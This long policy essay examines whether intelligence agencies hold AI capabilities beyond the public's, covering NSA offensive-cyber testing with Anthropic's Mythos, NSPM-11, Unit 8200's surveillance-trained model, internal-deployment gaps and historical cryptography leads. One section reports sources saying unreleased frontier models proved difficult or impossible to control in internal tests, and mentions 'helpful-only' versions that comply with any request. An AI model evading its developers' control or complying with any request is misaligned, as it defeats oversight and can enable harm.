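The NSA's use of Mythos seems to have grown more aggressive. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency started with its own systems, moved on to weaknesses in Microsoft's, and then explored attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, summarising a Financial Times report, states that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model. Neither account establishes that the engineers took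 part in live operations.

By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis. It was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A senior official who had recently left said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". These reports are good evidence that the NSA has tested Mythos for offensive use, since several news organisations reached similar conclusions from their own sources. They don't show that the agency has used the model to break into a foreign network, but it would be unlikely to announce this if it had.

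The NSA's red team, staff who attack the agency's systems to find weak points, has used Mythos to test internal networks. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His claim was widely repeated, but The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood.

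Even in the corrected story, the model found flaws in classified systems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. But a red team can give a model passwords, network maps or a machine inside the network to start from. Officials have not disclosed what this red team provided, so outsiders cannot compare the result with UK AISI's simulated attacks.

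The NSA then lost some of its access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls. The Commerce Department's controls were meant to keep foreigners from using the model, but they led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone. On 19 June, the NSA told some analysts that they would lose access. Its red teams also had to stop using Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Earlier versions may have stayed available under other arrangements. The restrictions kept the model from NSA analysts for at least some days before the administration lifted them.

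### What NSPM-11 tells agencies to do

A week before those controls, President Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view inside the White House that the agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly. Several of the memorandum's clauses address the delays.

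The White House gave agencies 120 days, until about 3 October, to revise their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the best models from several companies. The aim was to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. By the same date, agencies had to begin sharing data and models across their separate secure networks. Sharing could save a good deal of time if one agency accepts another's security checks, but agencies have often preferred to do their own.

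Officials also had 90 days to draw up a computing plan, including high-security facilities for AI "at scale" and a range for testing national security uses. Both depend on funding from Congress, so this clause is also tied to the $9 billion.

Another clause lets agencies adapt models themselves or "develop AI technologies internally" where a commercial product doesn't suit their security needs or mission. It sets no limit on size, so in principle it would cover a frontier model as well as a small program that recognises a rare dialect. The clause is not evidence that any agency has built a frontier model.

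Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief data scientist for operations, thinks the government can't match the AI companies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which he wrote with Horowitz, describes AI as a technology that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Few people outside government are better placed to judge. He could not reveal a secret programme if he knew of one, but he made this claim when he could have said nothing.

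The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos would fit such an exception well, but any claim that the agency has one would be a guess.

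The public text says only that the memorandum's classified annex covers "sensitive national security issues". If the White House assigned an agency to build its own large model, the order would plausibly be in the annex, but the annex could equally contain only routine material, such as rules for handling intercepts.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity between Trump's memorandum and Biden's policy than the White House admits. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that Trump's has no equivalent, which the group considers a serious loss. Trump's memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, but without detailed public rules, more depends on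 clauses the public can't read, such as the one in the NSA's contract with Anthropic.

### Models that agencies build or adapt

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's equivalent of the NSA, built the best-documented language model of any intelligence agency. It trained the model on intercepted conversations between Palestinians, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. The officer who led the project, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already described it in a little-noticed public lecture.

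The army set up a team after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, to run on an offline system, but OpenAI refused. Models of the time could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official speech but not the dialects people speak on the phone. Transcripts of such conversations are scarce online, but Unit 8200 had millions. A call telling someone to come out of a school and meet a friend has no intelligence value, but one source described it as "gold" for training a model.

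The unit made progress after October 2023, when reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined it. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

This is a lot of Arabic, but far less text than a frontier developer uses. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per adjustable value in the model for each fragment of text. The sources don't give the model's size, but if it had 70 billion adjustable values and the 100 billion words made 200 billion fragments, one pass through the data would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The largest public training runs have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. An agency can therefore build a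 useful specialised model with a modest computer, which makes such projects much easier to hide than a frontier model.

Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* contrasts the American purchase of $9 billion in chips with Israel's preference for developing its own systems. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Israeli army has also bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

There is less evidence about countries other than Israel. +972 Magazine reports that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing openly available information, and that British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. The Pentagon used a version of Claude altered for classified networks, and Anthropic's engineers have adapted Mythos at the NSA. "Adapting" could mean retraining the model on secret data, or only connecting it to the agency's software. Nobody has published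 a comparably detailed account of an American agency training a large model on intercepts, though it would be surprising if no agency had tried.

### What private data and tools add

The most obvious way for an agency to get unusual results from an ordinary model is to retrain it. The agency can continue the model's training on its own recordings, as Unit 8200 did with dialect. It may also have decades of translations that its linguists corrected by hand, which are the kind of worked examples developers use in post-training. The retrained model may understand a mumbled call from Nablus much better than the latest Claude does, even if it is worse at law or chemistry.

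Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A program searches the agency's files and gives the model the relevant entries along with the question. For example, an analyst might ask whether two men have ever met. The program finds that their phones were in the same café on 3 March, and that one of them later mentioned "our friend from the café" on a call. The model only has to connect these entries. Even the best public model could not answer without the files. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose staff worked on Unit 8200's model as reservists, considers retrieval the main benefit for intelligence agencies.

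Tools matter most in hacking. In UK AISI's hardest test, the model started without a password for the target company's systems. The NSA could give the same model a stolen password, a map of the network from an earlier operation and a security flaw that only the agency knows about. A model that fails the British test might then succeed against a real target, so its public score would understate the agency's abilities.

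The NSA also expects AI to help with routine work. Its cybersecurity chief said in September that AI can speed up analysis that takes days or weeks, according to *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Because the agency collects far more than its staff can read, faster analysis alone could turn up messages that nobody would otherwise have opened.

But private data don't stop a model from making things up, and secrecy means fewer people can notice. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told Defense One and others at an August conference that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. In Gaza, +972 Magazine's sources said, human approval of targets marked by the Israeli army's Lavender program was a "rubber stamp". Lavender marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants,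 and the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,000 mistakes in a list of 30,000 names.

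## Company models that governments have not seen

American agencies get their best language models from companies, whose own staff use them first. After pretraining a model, a company spends weeks or months post-training it, testing its safety, and making it cheap enough to run for millions of people. The company's engineers can start using the model long before this work is done.

### How long the gap lasts

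*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) documents gaps of a few weeks to half a year between a company's internal use of a model and its public launch or announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. The outside evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

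The public still could not use Mythos Preview after it was announced, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The public got its first model of that class on 9 June, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). That was 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff, and the public version had safeguards against hacking. In April the best Anthropic model the public could use was Opus 4.6, which had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Axios reported that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands". The difference was clearly large, although it can't be measured precisely because the first figure is a count and the second is a rough claim about ability.

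*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, puts the typical gap in early 2026 at about two months. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Two months is plausible given the other cases, though the gap varies a lot from model to model. OpenAI had o3 for more than four months before releasing it, since the model already existed when the company announced it.

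An unreleased model isn't necessarily secret. Anyone could read about o3 in December 2024, before its release. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, recounts that in 2025 OpenAI announced gold-medal performance on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition by a model it did not plan to release for months. A government could have learned of both models from the news. It is harder for a government to learn of a model that the developer hasn't mentioned.

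### Models held back in late 2026

By November 2026 some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop releasing frontier models altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and that had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

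Her sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports part of what they say. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders can't tell from either result how good the models are at hacking or biology.

Some delays have been public. Logan Kelly, who writes for the AI company Waxell, relays an Axios report that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after finding that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Because this delay comes before training, it holds the model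 back from Anthropic's own staff as well as its customers, so it doesn't widen the gap between what the two groups can use.

Besides safety, developers have a commercial reason to keep a model in-house. If a model speeds up AI research, its developer may gain more from using it than from selling it to customers, some of whom are competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that some important systems may never reach the public for this reason. The incentive is already substantial. Anthropic reported that its output of production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of that code.

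Employees may also have a less restricted version of a model that customers already use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal models read private code or start training runs. An agency that has tested the public version could therefore misjudge what the company's staff can do with the model.

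### Would the government know?

The America First Policy Institute argues that the government might not get access to a model that its developer doesn't plan to release. The 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so they never start if no release is planned. The June export controls had a similar gap. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the Commerce Department's letter, they covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If so, a foreign engineer at Anthropic whom the letter barred from Mythos 5 might have been free to use a better model.

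In the order, the White House partly addresses this by letting developers ask whether "model(s) under development" qualify as covered, so a company can bring in an unfinished model at any stage. The think tank acknowledges the clause but finds it unclear whether officials would get to test the model at that point. They would probably have to test it, at least briefly, because the benchmark is classified and a company can't run it itself and send in the score. But the clause only helps if a developer chooses to ask.

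The framework that followed in August doesn't seem to have closed this gap. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the framework restricts internal use for a month, but only once a release is planned. A company could still use the same model freely for the six months before the review.

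The largest developers tell the government more than the order calls for. By May, CAISI had tested unreleased models under agreements with the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes these agreements as extending government influence to a stage that companies had controlled almost alone. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported the encryption weaknesses that their unreleased models had found. METR, an outside group, examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk assessment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The think tank therefore overstates this when it writes that such models are "entirely unknown" to the government, but its more modest point holds because each company still decides which model to show and when.

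The accord signed at the White House in September asks companies to monitor their models during training as well as after release, but the resulting reports go to a committee of the company's own board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Although Trump called the accord morally binding, it creates no legal duty to tell the government anything.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started the company in 2024, and it has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute writes that the government has no visibility into it. That may be true, but the think tank would probably not know about a confidential briefing. The company was not among the five developers that had agreements with CAISI in May, and it did not sign the accord. A White House official said in August that the administration was talking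 to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but did not name the others, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### Three proposed remedies

The think tank's mildest proposal is for officials to read the "under development" clause broadly. They would state that a developer in the framework should give them access as soon as any internal model equals or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark. This needs no new law, and the companies already in the framework might well agree, but it would not affect companies that stay out.

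A stronger version would have the president require top companies to hand over such models, though the think tank names no statute that would let him do this. Kwon and Casper also note that to use any power to demand access, officials have to know what to ask for and from whom. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model goes outside the company. A company could use a model internally for years without complying, and officials might never find out.

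Both proposals also depend on knowing when a new model exists. Developers can adjust internal models continuously and split them into several variants, so there may be no moment when version 5 becomes version 6. If a company's best model improved slightly every week, the think tank's threshold would require 52 disclosures a year. The rule would work better if it applied only to improvements above a certain size.

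The remaining proposal would have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The reports would cover benchmark scores, how much computing power companies devote to running undisclosed models, and any weaknesses in the models or the systems around them. Biden tried something similar in an October 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

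Reporting by companies looks like the best place to start. It takes fewer resources than giving the government access to models, it doesn't create another copy of a valuable model that spies could steal, and it would tell officials which models to ask about. A company could still leave something out of its reports, so the NSA would need to test some of the models itself.

### Reports that companies already owe

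Developers are legally required to report on internal use of their models, but mostly to state and European officials. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, have nearly identical provisions on such reporting. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept detailed commitments as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | What the developer reports | Who receives it | How often |
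|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A confidential summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Its general safety framework, with detailed reports on models that count as being on the market | The European AI Office | Updates when a model's capabilities change materially |
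| The think tank's proposal | Benchmark scores, computing power and weaknesses | The NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and others | Perhaps monthly |

California may pass its reports to the federal government, and New York may pass its own to other government bodies. So the NSA could in principle read a summary of the risks from a model it has never tested. The summary would describe the company's own assessment without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking it. Both laws also require developers to review their safety measures before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

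Both states require faster reporting of accidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to incidents during internal use. California also protects employees who report the risk of such incidents, if managing that risk is part of their job.

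Europe's rules are potentially the most demanding. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories to the EU's code must tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models. But the code requires detailed reports only once a model is on the market. Under the AI Act, a model may count as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and uses that system in the EU, so purely internal use could qualify. How far this rule reaches is untested, and a developer that runs the model only in California could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply.

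These measures do little about Safe Superintelligence. Only "large" developers must provide the quarterly summaries. California defines these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a company with no product is unlikely to earn. The state laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so an efficient enough developer could build a very capable model below that threshold and not have to report it.

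### What early access gives a state

When a developer shares a model with the government early, the government briefly has a capability that the public lacks. If the NSA gets a model on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 May, the agency is 30 days ahead of the trusted partners and two months ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so people who rely on them might get something comparable around 1 September, six months after the NSA.

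The developer's staff are ahead of all of them, and rival developers may not be far behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But he also calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in this race, and by that standard 30 days is worth having.

It is less clear how much an agency can do with the time. Getting a model onto a classified network can take much of the month, and until then the agency can't safely use it with secret data. The order also calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA may use a model for spying or only for testing. It is also unclear who shares the advantage. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)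 notes that American allies outside the process have to guess how it will work.

The agency's discoveries in those 30 days can remain useful after its lead ends. If the NSA finds a flaw in a foreign network on 10 March, the flaw remains useful until somebody repairs it, which could take years. The partners may find the same flaw with their copies in April if it is in common software, but they won't be searching a Russian military system.

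The America First Policy Institute worries that a rival might steal an internal model that American agencies have never used, and attack with better tools than the defenders have. This is probably the best argument for giving agencies early access, though a copy held by the government also gives spies a second place to steal the model from.

The state's advantage is temporary mainly because developers release their models. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models in-house permanently, as some of their employees want, an agency with access would keep its advantage over everyone except the company. The current 30-day arrangement wouldn't provide that access, so the government would have to negotiate it separately or get Congress to require it.

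## Past cases of agencies ahead of public science

Early access to a company's model can put an agency weeks or months ahead of the public. In cryptography, agencies have sometimes been years ahead, and outsiders learned of it only long after they had lost that lead.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces had to distribute vast numbers of secret keys. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that a sender and a recipient had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. The report described a method in which the recipient adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper can't make out the speech, then subtracts the noise, which he can do because he made it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering whether ordinary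 encryption could work the same way. He proved within minutes that it could in principle.

His report of January 1970 relied on impossibly large tables. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just left a doctorate in number theory, found a practical method overnight, within six weeks of joining GCHQ, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. As in RSA, he multiplied two large primes to make the public number. The main difference from RSA is that the sender raises the message to the power of that number itself. With the primes 3 and 11 from the earlier example, the customer would raise 4 to the power 33 instead of 3, and would happen to get the same remainder, 31.

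Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, worked out how two people can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3, divides 2³ by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 4, divides 2⁴ by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, divides by 11 and takes the remainder. Both get 4, which they can use as the key. The eavesdropper sees 8 and 5 but not the secret numbers, and if the numbers are large enough, has no practical way to work out the key.

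Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976 and a simple key exchange method in November. Three researchers at MIT described RSA in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the general idea and more than three years ahead on RSA. Williamson, at GCHQ, wrote up the same key exchange method in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

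GCHQ gained little from its lead in public-key cryptography. It shared the method with allied agencies but decided, probably correctly, that it was too expensive to use on the computers of the time. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British had the mathematics without understanding its significance. Armies send keys down a chain of command, so they seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers the way a bank and its customers do. GCHQ's mathematicians didn't think of digital signatures.

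Diffie first heard hints of the British work in the early 1980s, after remarks by the NSA's director, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997 because Cocks was due to give a public talk and expected awkward questions.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages of its cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the secret key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables.

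Differential cryptanalysis is an attack on ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same and he can follow it without knowing the key. The tables do change the difference, but some results are more likely than others. For one DES table and one particular input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, where an even spread would give 2. If the attacker finds a likely enough chain of such steps through the rounds, he can recognise it in the encrypted messages and work back to the key.

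IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the substitution tables in DES to resist it. For any given difference between two inputs to a table, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. Each step of the attack therefore succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and ten steps in a row succeed less than once in a million tries. The best public attack of this type on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

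Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that the IBM team that designed DES withheld its design reasons after talking to the NSA, because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack many other ciphers. The team knew of the method by 1974. Public researchers began working on it in 1988 and published it in 1990, 14 to 16 years later.

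At a workshop in September 1977, experts complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria for DES. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, IBM replied that the NSA's testing had produced sensitive information. Many people suspected a back door. Coppersmith helped design DES and had an interest in defending it, but the public attacks support his account, since the tables resist the method unusually well.

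### Flame's forged signature

Flame was a spying program that researchers found in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. It could spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature.

The forgery exploited MD5, a method that reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. Signing systems sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one also works for the other. Flame's makers prepared two certificates, one harmless and one that would let them sign software as Microsoft, and added random-looking data until the fingerprints matched. They then got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless certificate and copied the signature to the other.

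Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, helped invent this kind of attack in 2007 and publish working code for it in June 2009. Flame's makers apparently carried out their attack in February 2010. Stevens found that they had used an unpublished variant and said its design had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

In a closer study, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens estimated that the attack took about 2⁴⁹·³ steps, around 27 times as many as the published one. An attempt would have taken three days on about 560 processor cores, which a university group could have managed. They found "no indications at all of superior techniques". The makers may have developed their variant before the public code appeared and seen no reason to replace it. Flame is therefore good evidence that a state kept a method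 secret, though not that the method was ahead of public science.

### A secret industry

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to hide whole factories, while Ellis's secret was only a few pages long. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used personnel records to show that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944 and made about 610,000 hires in all. He estimates that roughly half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on it before the war ended. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of American spending on the war.

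Manhattan Project managers told workers as little as possible, and investigators followed up more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943 investigators looked into several Southern clergymen who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Their source was a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

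No German or Japanese spy got inside the Manhattan Project, but Soviet intelligence did much better. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, describes how it learned of the British and American plans in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its bomb organisation, and later received detailed designs from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. Spying probably saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, so without it the American lead might have been more than five years.

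American officials didn't know how badly they had failed to protect the atomic bomb's secrets. In 1944, the Manhattan Project's internal history stated that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The public learned of a fourth spy at Los Alamos only in 2019, according to the laboratory.

In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, a sign that their research had become secret. A similar silence would be harder to interpret in AI, because companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons.

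The Manhattan Project shows that a state can hide a huge industry from its own public. The US government did so for about three years, during a world war in which newspapers accepted censorship, and then revealed the secret itself by dropping the bomb.

### When outsiders found the flaws

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials listen in. Before each call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing the key for that call, encrypted with another key that the government could obtain. The field also included a 16-bit checksum for detecting false fields, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.

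The NSA gave a card with a related chip to Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, and let him publish whatever he found. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls noticing that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until one passed. The other phone would then accept the call, but a wiretapper would find no usable key. Blaze sent the NSA his paper in April 1994, and the government later abandoned Clipper. The agency had designed the system in a hurry, so the flaw probably came more from inadequate checking than from a lack of mathematical knowledge.

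The NSA kept Skipjack, the cipher inside the Clipper chip, secret until 24 June 1998. The next day, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) reported an attack, found after several hours of analysis, on a version with 16 of the 32 rounds. Within about a year, researchers had published an attack on 31 rounds, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key.

The new attack did not break the full Skipjack cipher, but *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) reports that an ordinary computer could break it in seconds if three of its 320 simple mixing operations were removed. The public results do not show whether the NSA knew exactly how much protection the cipher needed or was lucky that the attack stopped one round short.

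Outsiders also spotted the suspected back door in Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST later dropped. Dual EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve. In August 2007, about a year after it became a standard, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number connecting them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict the generator's later output. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of having done this. Snowden's documents strengthened the suspicion six years later.

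### The record in AI

In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency ran an operation called Sable Spear against Chinese fentanyl traffickers. It identified twice as many suspicious companies and five times as many suspicious people as human analysts alone had found. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that the contractor, Rhombus Power, had used generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases.

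This was early use, but it is weak evidence of a secret lead in the technology. Rhombus was a Silicon Valley company working with unclassified data, and officials publicised the results and shared them with Beijing. Text-generating programs were not secret either. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

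By May 2024 thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that ran on models from several companies. Microsoft had just begun offering GPT-4 for top-secret networks, 14 months after its public release, and officials still had to approve it. Bajak's sources would not say whether the CIA was using anything more impressive in secret.

The other main advances also came from companies and universities. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. In 2017, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an influential method for training models on human preferences. Governments funded a good deal of university AI research, but most of it was open.

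*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classifies 35 American innovations by whether the government led the project, meaning it decided when to start and stop the work and acquired the result. The government led 78 percent of the very expensive projects and 57 percent of those with both civilian and harmful uses, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Because there are so few cases, classifying one or two differently could change these figures noticeably.

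The study also asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Assuming the United States develops the first such system by 2035, they put the chance that a government-led project will build it at 34 percent, with an average uncertainty range of 11 to 61 percent. They put the chance that a government laboratory will do all the work itself at only 4 percent. If the government leads, they put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent, which makes about 16 percent overall.

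None of these figures is the probability of a secret project, because a project led by the government can still be public. The government also led the Apollo programme, and people around the world watched the moon landing on television.

### What made the leads possible

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography took three people and hardly any equipment. Small groups can also make major advances in AI. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, had only eight authors. A small team at the NSA could find a better way to train models, or to get more out of a commercial one, and keep it secret. But the team would need a lot of chips to test a training method at full scale, and more to build a frontier model with it. Secret techniques are therefore much more plausible than secret frontier models.

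Cryptographic secrets also lasted because few outsiders worked on cryptography. Cocks told Chalkdust that hardly anyone outside government did so in 1973. According to *The Legacy of DES*, an essay on Schneier's website, the NSA did all American cryptography research before DES. By the time of Flame, cryptography was a large academic field, and the public attack was better than the secret one Flame used.

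AI resembles this later period. Thousands of researchers at competing companies and universities work on similar problems, so if an agency found a better method, someone else would probably find it fairly soon. In 2026, companies told the NSA about new weaknesses in encryption, although the agency may already have known about them.

Money matters most for large projects. The US government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and paid for the factories, the materials and the staff. Private companies fund most frontier AI development, and an agency that wanted its own model would have to compete with them for chips and specialists.

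The Manhattan Project's official history attributed its secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, and less to fear of the law. An AI project in peacetime couldn't count on the same loyalty. In November 2026, more than two dozen people talked to one reporter about unreleased models, though most of them risked much less than an official who leaks details of a classified programme.

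### Leads that nobody can count

Ellis writes that agencies usually reveal cryptographic secrets only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. Historians therefore see mostly the leads that have ended. Suppose an agency made ten discoveries in 2000, public researchers matched five by 2010, and the agency then admitted it had been first. If the other five are still secret, a historian in 2026 would find five leads of at most ten years and miss the five that have already lasted 26.

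Flame may be similarly misleading, because its makers may have used a method they were willing to expose and held back a better one. Blaze, quoted by Network Computing, wrote that he would expect agencies to be "very reluctant to risk exposing a new cryptanalytic technique" in malware. Fillinger and Stevens doubt this explanation, because nobody had publicly shown how to reconstruct such an attack from one certificate, and makers worried about exposure could have used the public code.

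Selective disclosure can also make agencies look better than they are. GCHQ had a reason to announce that it had beaten Stanford and MIT, but an agency that spent five years on a method a university had already published would have little reason to say so. Without a record of the secret failures, nobody can calculate how often agencies get ahead of public science.

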